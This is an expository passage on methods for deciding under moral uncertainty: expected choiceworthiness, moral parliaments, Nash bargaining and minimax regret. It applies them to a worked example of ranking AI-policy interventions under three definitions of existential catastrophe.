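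**Variance scaling** uses every option, not just the two extremes. The adviser divides each gain by the standard deviation of the gains under that definition, which is the square root of their variance (the average squared distance from their mean). This makes the variance the same under each definition. With the five options weighted equally, the standard deviations are about 2.6, 4.5 and 3.4 points.

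**Best-to-zero scaling** makes the gap between the best possible outcome and one with no value the same size under every definition. The example's 0-or-1 scores already meet this condition, because an open future scores 1 and extinction scores 0 under all three definitions. The scaling therefore leaves the scores unchanged, and *s* is 1.

**Fixed-reference scaling** picks two outcomes and assumes that the difference between them matters equally on every view. MacAskill and Assadi's example is the actual world and the same world except that someone has stubbed a toe. If the adviser picks extinction and an open future, the method again gives the original scores.

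| Option | Best-to-zero | Range | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Central project | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Transparency work | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Deals with AIs | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Open release | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns use different units, so only the order within each column is meaningful. The Central project ranks first in all three columns. Open release falls just below no action under range and variance scaling because, compared with best-to-zero scaling, both give less weight to gains under the curtailed-potential definition relative to gains under the extinction definition.

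A different reference point can change which intervention ranks first. Suppose the adviser uses a disaster that kills 1% of the world's population, after which society recovers. If extinction matters only because of the people it kills, it might be 100 times as bad as this disaster. If the loss of future generations matters as well, curtailed potential might be 500 times as bad. Then *s* is 5, and the scores are 4.9 for Open release, 4.0 for Transparency work and −4.4 for the Central project.

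Range and variance scaling are appealing because they give each view a say in proportion to its credence. Ted Lockhart defended range scaling by comparing it to democratic voting, where everyone's vote counts equally however strongly they feel. MacAskill and colleagues think range scaling fails by that standard, because a view that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes gets too much influence. They imagine someone who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If the worst possible outcome on the first view is 10 billion lives of agony, range scaling across all possible choices makes a single lie equally bad, so the person shouldn't lie to a murderer even to save their family. Variance scaling reduces this problem, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend it for views that have no real common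 scale.

Equal say is harder to defend when people can compare the stakes directly. If someone adds animals to a theory that used to count only humans, range scaling lowers the value of a human life to fit the animals into the same range, though nothing about humans has changed. It also rules out a person gradually coming to think that less is at stake in the world. For these reasons, MacAskill and colleagues reject range and variance scaling as accounts of how moral views really compare.

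Both methods can also depend on which options the adviser lists. If a new law bans Open release in the running example, the range shrinks from 7 points to 5 under the extinction definition and from 10 to 8 under the curtailed-potential definition. Deals with AIs then scores 0.26 and Transparency work 0.20, so they swap second and third place even though neither option has changed. Using the range across every conceivable option would prevent this, but nobody knows what that range is. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options.

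MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory for views that rank options but don't measure how much better one is than another. Each option's score under a view is the number of options below it minus the number above it. In the running example, the credence-weighted Borda scores are 1.2 for Transparency work, 0.8 for the Central project, −0.2 for Deals with AIs, −0.8 for no action and −1.0 for Open release. Transparency work wins because it is second under two definitions and third under the other, while the Central project's 10-point gain counts only as a first place. The adviser knows the size of the gains, so the Borda rule discards useful information, but it shows how much the Central project's lead depends on that one large number.

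### When a barely credible definition takes over

Expected choiceworthiness multiplies credence by stakes, so very high stakes can outweigh a very low credence. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. Suppose the adviser's credence in the curtailed-potential definition is 1%, and the other two definitions share the remaining 99% in the same 4-to-3 proportion as before. Open release still ranks first if *s* is above about 149. If *s* is above 1,000, as it might be for someone who counts all future generations only under that definition, a credence of about 0.15% is enough.

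Plant gives a starker case, in which a donor is about to give a malaria charity enough money to save one child's life. Someone then produces evidence that another charity reliably converts people to a religion and so, if the religion is true, saves them from eternal damnation. The donor has almost no credence in the religion, but if it is true, saving a soul is incomparably more valuable than saving a life, so the second charity has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

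The problem can keep getting worse, as it does in MacAskill and Assadi's series of increasingly extreme views about how much better the best use of resources is than typical uses. The credences for these views in the table are invented, and each is a tenth of the one before.

| Value of the best use, compared with typical uses | Credence | Credence × value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
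| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 billion | 0.09% | 9 million |

The second-to-last step matters more than the one before it unless the credence falls at least a hundredfold. MacAskill and Assadi think it would be irrational to be that much more confident in one speculative figure than in the next. They take this escalation as a sign that some ways of comparing views, including variance and fixed-reference scaling, give extreme views too much weight.

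Infinite stakes cause a further problem. If breaking a moral rule is infinitely bad on some view, any nonzero credence in that view makes the expected choiceworthiness of breaking it negative infinity. But there is probably another view, just as strange, on which *keeping* the rule is infinitely bad. Once every option could be infinitely good or infinitely bad, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and can't rank the options.

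Several remedies exist, and all of them have costs:

- **Accept the result.** If the stakes really are that high, perhaps they should dominate. This still gives no answer when the stakes are infinite on both sides.
- **Give extreme views no credence.** MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident. A credence of zero means that no evidence could ever change one's mind, even if every thoughtful person came to accept the view.
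- **Put a limit on value.** If *s* can't be higher than 10, the adviser needs a credence of at least 13% in the curtailed-potential definition before Open release wins. But someone has to choose the limit, and a limit of 3 would give a different winner from a limit of 4 at the original credences. Theories with bounded value can also make today's choices depend on how much good there was in the distant past.
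- **Use range scaling.** No view can then have higher stakes than another, so the escalation can't begin. The cost is that a real difference in stakes disappears too.
- **Spread credence over several scales.** A view on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die might mean that lying is infinitely bad, or that lying is bad to an ordinary degree and deaths hardly matter. MacAskill and colleagues show that a modest credence in the second interpretation can be enough to stop the view from taking over. They admit that the first seems more natural.

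MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that small chance would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, and nobody would have responded by lowering their estimate of how bad the end of the world would be. MacAskill and colleagues expect whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty to solve it for moral uncertainty too, but they don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory solution.

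It matters whether high stakes come from a definition the adviser takes seriously or one added for completeness. At a credence of 30%, there is strong reason to let the curtailed-potential definition influence the decision, and a high *s* is a reason to examine it more closely. If the top-ranked intervention depends on a definition with a credence of 0.1%, small errors in that credence could matter more than everything else the adviser knows.

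### Setting and defending the credences

Extreme credences in the definitions are harder to defend than moderate ones. MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding extreme credences in ethics. First, ethics is difficult, and a mistake about one consideration can overturn a whole view. Second, informed and thoughtful people disagree about it. Third, people are generally overconfident. In the studies they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time, and those who put the chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13% of the time. These studies used factual questions, but there is little reason to expect people to do better in ethics.

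Past changes of mind are an indirect test of whether someone's credences are too high. If someone was 99% confident in a moral view last year and has since abandoned it, they were probably overconfident. An adviser who has moved from the extinction definition to a wider one, or back again, should be wary of assigning 95% to the definition they now favour.

The credences should also rest on reasons the adviser can state, such as the extinction definition's neglect of permanent dictatorship or the difficulty of judging which futures are good. The adviser should count each reason only once. Suppose the horror of dictatorship has already raised the credence in the curtailed-potential definition from 0.2 to 0.3. If the adviser also uses it to raise *s* from 1 to 2, the two changes together triple that definition's weight relative to a point of extinction risk, before the other definitions' credences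 are lowered.

It helps to write down the credences before calculating the ranking, so that no one can adjust them to favour a project they already like. The adviser can then check whether the values they imply are acceptable. Credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 imply that permanent AI rule is 40% as good as an open future, and a closed human regime 70% as good. An adviser who thinks 70% is far too high for a permanent dictatorship should reconsider either the credences or the assumption that *s* is 1.

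The top-ranked intervention often stays the same across a range of credences. With *s* at 1 and the other two credences in their original proportion, the Central project ranks first if the credence in the curtailed-potential definition is below about 39%. Transparency work ranks first from there to 60%, and Open release ranks first above that. If the credence in the curtailed-potential definition stays at 30% instead, Deals with AIs overtakes the Central project once the credence in the extinction definition passes about 56%. The adviser therefore has to defend only a range around the original figures, and someone who can't choose a single set of credences can check several.

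## Bargaining between definitions: the moral parliament

Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires an exchange rate between the definitions, and a wrong rate can put the wrong project first. Negotiators can reach a deal without an exchange rate. For example, a union and an employer can agree on a contract without working out whether a day's holiday matters more to the staff than its cost matters to the owners. An adviser who can't find a common scale could therefore imagine advocates for each definition and ask what deal they would strike.

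### Delegates in proportion to credence

Nick Bostrom sketched the *moral parliament*, an idea he was developing with Toby Ord, in the 2009 blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

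Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every vote. Bostrom avoids this by having the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a large bloc a reason to make deals with a small one. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. Bostrom imagines someone with a 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. This person would live mostly for themselves but might give some income to research on existential risk, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on everything else to win the issue they care about most.

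Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the sketch. They keep the pretended lottery and let delegates propose new options or trade votes on one motion for votes on another. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has a 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates matter too, 10% that all animals do, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry.

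Kira's most credible theory recommends the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, since most delegates firmly oppose the pie, some firmly oppose the clams and none strongly objects to the curry. This is a guess, because the model doesn't determine exactly which deals the delegates would make.

The running example shows why that matters. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a parliament of 100 has 40 delegates for the extinction definition, 30 for the disempowerment definition and 30 for the curtailed-potential definition. If they vote on two options at a time, and each delegate backs the option with the larger gain under their own definition, then

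- the Central project beats Transparency work by 70 to 30
- Transparency work beats Deals with AIs by 60 to 40
- Deals with AIs beats the Central project by 70 to 30.

Each of these three options loses to one of the others, so the order of the votes determines the winner. For example, if the first vote is between the Central project and Transparency work, the Central project wins and then loses to Deals with AIs. Newberry and Ord regard cycles like this as a major theoretical defect of the approach. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes a follow-up comment in which Bostrom acknowledged that the model had no rule for setting the agenda. The model also did not fully specify which tactics, such as blackmail, the delegates may not use.

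Putting every option on one ballot removes the problem of voting order, but the result still depends on what the groups agree to. If they make no agreements, Deals with AIs wins with 40 votes. If the other two groups unite behind Transparency work, it wins with 60. The extinction delegates could then offer to back the Central project, which the disempowerment delegates much prefer to Transparency work. The adviser needs a theory of bargaining to predict the final result.

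### Nash's formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and use a standard solution from bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Let g₁(A) be option A's gain under the first definition, d₁ the gain under that definition at the disagreement point, and c₁ the adviser's credence in it. The bargain is the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

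(g₁(A) − d₁)^c₁ × (g₂(A) − d₂)^c₂ × (g₃(A) − d₃)^c₃

where ^ means "to the power of". An option doesn't qualify if it leaves any party worse off than at the disagreement point.

The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the same option also maximises

c₁ × log(g₁(A) − d₁) + c₂ × log(g₂(A) − d₂) + c₃ × log(g₃(A) − d₃).

This formula is expected choiceworthiness with each gain replaced by its logarithm. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so raising one party's gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 5 to 10. The formula therefore favours options that give every party something.

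This is also why bargaining needs no common scale. If the adviser decides that everything under the curtailed-potential definition matters 500 times as much as before, every option's total increases by the same constant, c₃ × log 500, because log(500 × gain) = log 500 + log gain. The ranking therefore stays the same. Under expected choiceworthiness, the same change would move Open release from fourth place to first. Bargaining is an improvement if there is no true exchange rate between the definitions, but if there is one, the formula leaves it out.

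Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate how bargaining favours compromise using two theories and three options. The first option is worth 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, the second option is worth 0 and 1, and the compromise is worth 0.7 under both. With a disagreement point of zero, bargaining selects the compromise at any credence in the first theory from 0.3 to 0.7. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would select it over the same range if the two scales were comparable as they stand. But if the second theory's stakes were ten times as high, then at equal credences the compromise would have an expected choiceworthiness of 3.85 and the second option 5, while bargaining would still select the compromise.

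### What happens if nobody agrees?

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is what would happen if talks failed, such as a strike or a lawsuit. Imaginary parties have no such fallback, so the person imagining them has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including doing nothing and giving each theory its worst available result.

Suppose first that failure to agree means no action. The Central project, Deals with AIs and Open release are each worse than no action under at least one definition, so the parties can't agree on any of them alone. Transparency work is better under all three, but a lottery can improve on it. If the Central project has probability *x* and Transparency work the rest, the gains are 1 + 3*x*, 2 + 8*x* and 2 − 8*x*, and the bargain maximises

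0.4 × log(1 + 3x) + 0.3 × log(2 + 8x) + 0.3 × log(2 − 8x).

The maximum is at *x* = 0.087, or about 9%. Giving some probability to any other option would lower the total.

If failure instead means the worst option under each definition, the disagreement point is −2 (Open release), −3 (Deals with AIs) and −6 (the Central project). The gains over that point are 3 + 3*x*, 5 + 8*x* and 8 − 8*x*, and the best *x* is about 46%. The last three columns of the table show each bargain's expected gain over no action, in percentage points.

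| If they fail to agree | Central project | Transparency work | Extinction | Disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No action | 9% | 91% | +1.3 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Worst option under each definition | 46% | 54% | +2.4 | +5.7 | −1.7 |

In the second bargain, the curtailed-potential delegates accept a result that is worse for them than doing nothing, because they compare it with a loss of 6 points. They could reasonably object that nobody has to start the Central project, so nobody should be able to threaten them with it. Doing nothing seems the more natural disagreement point when the question is whether to adopt a new policy.

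But it gives a lot of power to anyone content with the status quo. Suppose the credence in the curtailed-potential definition is only 1%, and the other two definitions share the rest in the same proportion as before. The Central project's probability rises only to about 24%, because above 25% the curtailed-potential delegates would prefer no deal. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would mean choosing the Central project outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than expected choiceworthiness does, but that a theory with a tiny credence can still determine the result if the disagreement point favours it.

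Using the worst available option as the disagreement point creates a different problem, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone adds a proposal that would shift 50 percentage points of probability from the open future to extinction. This moves the disagreement point to −50 under every definition, and the bargain then gives the Central project a probability of 100%. With the disagreement point that far away, logarithms are nearly linear over the relevant gains, so bargaining behaves much like expected choiceworthiness.

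Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point with a grant-maker who receives a pointless proposal to inject rats with random chemicals, which shouldn't affect the choice between the serious proposals. They propose taking each theory's worst result only from options that no other option beats on every theory. This removes the reckless proposal and brings the Central project back to 46%.

### Deciding separately and tossing coins

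Bargaining can also give different answers depending on how many decisions a person considers at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one but gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping homeless people but gives much more weight to not killing. The table gives the value of each combination of choices under the utilitarian theory, then under the common-sense one.

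| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny takes the choices together, the bargaining solution is to let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, a combination both theories rate at 9 out of 10. If she takes them separately, each is a direct conflict between two equally credible theories, and the bargaining solution is to toss a fair coin for each. She then has a one-in-four chance of both killing someone and neglecting extinction risk, which both theories rate as nearly the worst result.

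Ideally a decision-maker would consider every choice in her life at once, but nobody can, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping is arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this difficulty as long as every theory treats the issues as separable. A legislature would also face the question of which choices to group together. Delegates who opposed the Central project might accept it in return for strict limits on surveillance, but only if both were negotiated together.

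Another objection concerns splitting money. James is unsure whether to give to a charity for poor people or one for animals, and every extra dollar to either does as much good as the one before. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he will give everything to one charity, unless the two tie. Many people would rather split the money, and bargaining seems to support splitting. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result and James has a 60% credence in the theory that favours poor people, the charity for poor people gets 60% of the money.

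However, the formula is equally satisfied if James tosses a weighted coin and gives everything to poor people with probability 60% and everything to animals with probability 40%. The expected amount of good, by each theory's standard, is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. Bargaining protects a theory from a low *expected* result, but the coin could still send all the money to the cause the other theory favors.

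For these reasons, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude in their 2019 paper that bargaining is worse than at least the form of expected choiceworthiness that uses range or variance scaling. But in the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they call it an open question which approach is better.

### Giving each theory its own budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) are more optimistic in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, which starts from the same wish to split donations. In their example, Jane has a 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming pills as on soup kitchens, and a 40% credence in one on which the reverse is true. If the two scales are comparable, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split her money 60 to 40. They say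 that some large donors already do something similar with billions of dollars.

*Moral Marketplace Theory* treats each moral theory as a person who owns a share of the money equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. If these owners can't agree, each spends their own share as they like. They make a deal only if it is better for all of them than spending separately, and the Nash bargaining solution determines which deal they make.

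Sometimes a deal is clearly worthwhile. Suppose Jane is instead evenly split between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. One owner would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. If both think malaria nets do some good, they should pool their money and buy nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score a split of the money as 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the first theory and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the second, where *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares spent on fertility treatment, contraception and nets. Both scores are 0 if the owners act alone and 3 if all the money goes on nets.

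Michael Plant proposed an earlier version, which also allows trades over time. If one side cares intensely about not eating meat and the other slightly prefers eating it, the second could concede every dinner in return for, say, more charity work later. Plant thinks this gives even the stronger side a reason not to impose its will, since it will want the other's cooperation in future. He rates bargaining, expected choiceworthiness and My Favourite Theory on eight desirable features. Bargaining and expected choiceworthiness each get six ticks, but bargaining gets question marks for the other two features, while expected choiceworthiness gets crosses for needing a common scale and for not justifying splits of resources between worldviews. The second cross won't count against expected choiceworthiness for anyone who thinks such splitting is a mistake. Plant also gives it a tick for avoiding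 fanaticism, although he argues in the same post that it is fanatical.

One open question is whether the parliament would support learning. A delegate who is certain of a theory has no reason to let the person study ethics if that would probably reduce the theory's seats. Plant suggests adding some undecided delegates.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also answer the objection about Jenny by proposing that a person should consider together whatever plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on one of her four combinations, so she should treat the two choices as one. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the theory doesn't require it. The rule seems sensible, although it leaves some doubt about how it applies to a legislature that could vote on a large package of laws but rarely does.

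In the running example, each definition's advocates enter the marketplace backing their favourite option. When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each side a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. Deals with AIs would have a 40% chance of being chosen, and the Central project and Open release 30% each. The lottery's expected gains are +2.6 under the extinction definition, +1.5 under the disempowerment definition and −1.4 under the curtailed-potential definition.

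Every side can do better by making a deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the credences out of Nash's formula at this stage because the tickets already reflect them. The solution gives Transparency work a probability of 48%, Deals with AIs 29% and the Central project 23%. The curtailed-potential side gives up Open release entirely, and the others each accept a lower chance of their favourite. The expected gains improve to +2.9, +2.4 and −1.0.

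The curtailed-potential side is still worse off than with no action, because this starting point entitles the other sides to back projects that are harmful under the curtailed-potential definition. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that proportional splitting between soup kitchens and deworming is attractive partly because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming. AI policies often do affect each other's aims. For example, the Central project concentrates power and Open release disperses it.

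### Projects that can't be divided

A government can't carry out 9% of an international AI project. Giving the project 9% of its intended budget would probably produce less than 9% of the benefit, because the project makes AI safer by being far enough ahead to slow down, and a small laboratory with no lead couldn't do that.

The government could hold a lottery, using the percentages as odds. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this approach for a person who can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and who has a 10% credence in a theory that says to push. Under the lottery, the person would have a 10% chance of killing the man despite being 90% confident that killing him is wrong. One of the three authors finds randomising plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". A lottery with a 9% chance of creating the most powerful institution in the world would be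 hard to defend in public for similar reasons.

Their alternative is to bargain as if there will be a lottery, then choose the option with the highest probability, much as Bostrom's parliament does. This method selects Transparency work under all three disagreement points, with probabilities of 91%, 54% and 48%. But a small change in credence can change which policy is chosen. If the disagreement point is each definition's worst option, the Central project overtakes Transparency work once the credence in the curtailed-potential definition falls from 30% to below about 28%.

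A government could also rule out lotteries from the start and apply Nash's formula only to whole options. If the disagreement point is no action, Transparency work is the only option that improves on it under every definition. If the disagreement point is each definition's worst option, Transparency work wins again, because the Central project, Deals with AIs and Open release are each the worst under some definition and so score zero. But with this second disagreement point, any option that ranks last under even one definition scores zero, no matter how little credence that definition has, so adding one eccentric definition to the list could eliminate the best policy.

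Changing the project may be more useful, and Newberry and Ord's delegates can propose new options. Suppose, again with invented figures, that strong outside checks on the Central project would cut the added probability of a closed human regime from 16 points to 8, but would slow the project so that it lowered the probability of extinction by 3 points instead of 4. If its effect on permanent AI rule stayed the same, its gains would be +3, +9 and +1. With no action as the disagreement point, bargaining would choose this version outright, even though Transparency work is slightly better under the curtailed-potential definition. Expected choiceworthiness would also rank it first, with 4.2 against 2.8 for the original project, but only if someone had already added it to the list of options.

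### Rethink Priorities' parliament tool

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built an online *Moral Parliament Tool* that lets people try several of these rules on the same problem. Users choose a set of worldviews and give each some delegates. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a list of scores between 0 and 1 for how much things such as animals, future people and preventing harm matter. The tool includes 19 hypothetical charitable projects, each with a size, a chance of success or of backfiring, and a description of who benefits. It uses these to calculate how much each worldview supports each project, then divides the money by the method the user selects.

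Rethink Priorities used it to model the effective altruism community. Based on a 2019 survey, utilitarians of various kinds got two-thirds of the seats. The parliament then divided money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. The worldviews and projects stayed the same, but the results changed greatly with the method:

| Method | Where the money went |
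|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Catastrophic risk |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Spread across several causes |
| Moral marketplace | Spread most widely |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as the marketplace |

Ranked choice voting always gives everything to one project, because the delegates vote on projects instead of budgets. Approval voting favours projects that delegates from many worldviews find acceptable, even if none of them ranks those projects first. In the tool, extra money for a project does less and less good, which favours splitting the budget between projects, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption.

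The results also depended on forecasts of a project's benefits. The Cassandra Fund, one of the projects, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. In a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally, it did poorly at first under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the project's potential benefits by ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not. This is consistent with the claim that bargaining needs no common scale, because the change improved one project relative to the others, whereas a change of scale would multiply the value of every project under a worldview by the same factor.

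Rethink Priorities has since adapted the tool to other allocation problems, such as dividing money among global health charities when the delegates disagree about how much animals matter. An adviser could similarly enter the three definitions of catastrophe as worldviews. Choosing the numbers would be the hard part. Rethink Priorities' team spent many hours discussing the settings for its hypothetical projects and struggled to agree.

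## Minimising the largest regret

Bargaining doesn't need an exchange rate between the definitions, but it still uses credences to weight them. An adviser may have no credences they can defend, perhaps because the ministers who will read the analysis disagree about them. The *minimax regret* rule doesn't need credences. The adviser works out how far each option falls short of the best available option under each definition, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

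Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, suggested the rule while reviewing a book by another statistician, Abraham Wald. If gᵢ(A) is option A's gain under definition *i*, its regret under that definition is

rᵢ(A) = (highest gain of any option under *i*) − gᵢ(A).

In the running example, the highest gain under the extinction definition is 5 points, from Deals with AIs. Transparency work gains 1 point, so its regret is 4. The full table is:

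| Option | Extinction | Disempowerment | Curtailed potential | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transparency work | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Central project | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No action | 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Open release | 7 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Deals with AIs | 0 | 13 | 6 | 13 |

Transparency work ranks first under minimax regret because its largest regret, 8, is the smallest of any option's. Expected choiceworthiness ranked the Central project first. Averaging these regrets with the same credences would too, because averaging regrets always gives the same ranking as averaging gains. Minimax regret gives a different result because it uses only each option's largest regret.

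### Why not choose the best worst case?

Wald's rule was maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible result is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) recounts that Savage thought maximin too pessimistic.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) gives the example of someone who suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Someone following maximin would buy a new ladder, and no test of the old one could change that, since a defective ladder might pass. Minimax regret also leads to buying if there is no test, because the largest regret is 2 for buying and 9 for using the old ladder. But suppose a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Using the old ladder only if it passes has an expected regret of 0.9 if the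 ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Both are below 2, so minimax regret leads to following the test.

Policy choices can have the same structure. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well the present policy works and has only votes as evidence about a new policy. Under maximin, the planner keeps the present policy however people vote, because the new one could still turn out worse, whereas under minimax regret the planner switches if enough people prefer the new one.

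Maximin has a different fault in the running example, where it ignores two of the three definitions. If the adviser scores each option by its chance of an acceptable outcome, every option scores lowest under the curtailed-potential definition, the strictest of the three. Maximin therefore chooses Open release, which has a 64% chance of an acceptable outcome under that definition. Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that, more generally, a scenario in which every option does badly can settle the choice, even if the options hardly differ in that scenario. Regret avoids this by comparing each option with the best one available in the same scenario.

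### Choosing without credences

The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career on *ambiguity*, where people can list the possibilities but can't credibly assign them probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) starts by ruling out any option that another option matches or beats in every case. In the running example, this rules out taking no action, because Transparency work is better under all three definitions. None of the remaining options is best in every case, so nobody can show that one of them is optimal. Manski thinks the most anyone can claim is that a choice is "reasonable", and treats minimax regret as one reasonable rule among several. The rule is attractive because it weighs both kinds of mistake, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better, by how much worse the outcome would be.

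This modest defence concerns uncertainty about facts. In Manski's framework, society decides what counts as welfare and researchers list what might be true. But an adviser who is unsure which definition of catastrophe is right is unsure about the welfare measure. Minimax regret has some precedent for that kind of uncertainty too. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes a 2012 study that applied the rule across different weights on environmental and growth objectives and across uncertain facts about the climate.

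The rule can also suit a group whose members are each sure of a different definition. Savage proposed a version for groups such as juries, whose members share values but disagree about the facts. The group picks the option that minimises the largest regret of any member. Any alternative would leave at least one member with a regret at least as large. But Savage also called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because the number of people who hold a view makes no difference. If 99 ministers are split between the extinction and disempowerment definitions and one accepts the curtailed-potential definition, the rule treats them as it would treat three equal groups.

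Minimax regret is regularly used outside AI. Anderson and Zachary describe how Britain's National Grid uses it to decide each year which reinforcements to the electricity network to start. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to choose a climate policy across 100 versions of a model.

No AI policy analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the rule to rank interventions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) provides some of the necessary inputs by listing the harms of a mistake in each direction for governments considering a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction, while wrongly signing could deprive a country of economic, medical and military benefits and leave it behind countries that stay out or cheat. Calculating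 regrets would require putting all these harms on one scale. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the rule to training AI agents. It looks for behaviour that keeps expected regret low even when an adversary chooses the hardest mix of tasks.

### Changing the list of options

Suppose a new law makes the Central project impossible. The highest gain under the disempowerment definition falls from 10 points to 2, which lowers every other option's regret under that definition by 8. The largest regret for Deals with AIs drops from 13 to 6, and the largest regret for Open release drops from 11 to 7. Deals with AIs now ranks above Open release instead of below it, although neither option has changed.

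The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection early on. Savage illustrated it with a shopper who would have bought chicken, hears that the butcher also has goose, and asks for duck. Savage replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option, and that it is a rule of thumb for cases where "best" is too hard to define. He added that the same behaviour wouldn't be strange in a banquet committee, which might be about to agree on chicken, learn that goose is available, and compromise on duck. The reply is fairly convincing for a group, because a new option can change what its members are giving up, but less so for one adviser trying to work out which policy is better.

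In the running example, removing the Central project changes the lower places but not the winner, Transparency work. Adding an option, however, can change the winner. Suppose a sixth proposal, in which one government seizes all advanced AI by force, lowers the probability of permanent AI rule by 15 percentage points and of an open future by 20, raises the probability of a closed human regime by 35, and leaves extinction unchanged. Its gain is +15 under the disempowerment definition and −20 under the curtailed-potential definition. Its largest regret is 24, so it comes last. Yet adding it raises the largest regret of Transparency work from 8 to 13 and leaves the Central project's at 10, so the Central project now wins.

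Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the only best one in some scenario, someone can in principle always design a new option whose addition makes the original one the winner. They warn that companies bidding for public contracts could exploit this. It works only if the new option is better than all the others in at least one scenario, so an adviser can safely ignore proposals that are bad under every definition. Proposals that nobody would carry out are harder to deal with, because the adviser has to judge which ones are serious.

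One possible remedy is to compare each option with the median option instead of the best. Transparency work then wins whether or not the list of options includes seizing AI by force. But Anderson and Zachary also show that, under mild conditions, any rule that uses ordinary regrets and is never affected by irrelevant options is equivalent to an expected-value calculation with some set of probabilities. An adviser who wants to use ordinary regrets without credences must therefore accept that irrelevant options can sometimes affect the result.

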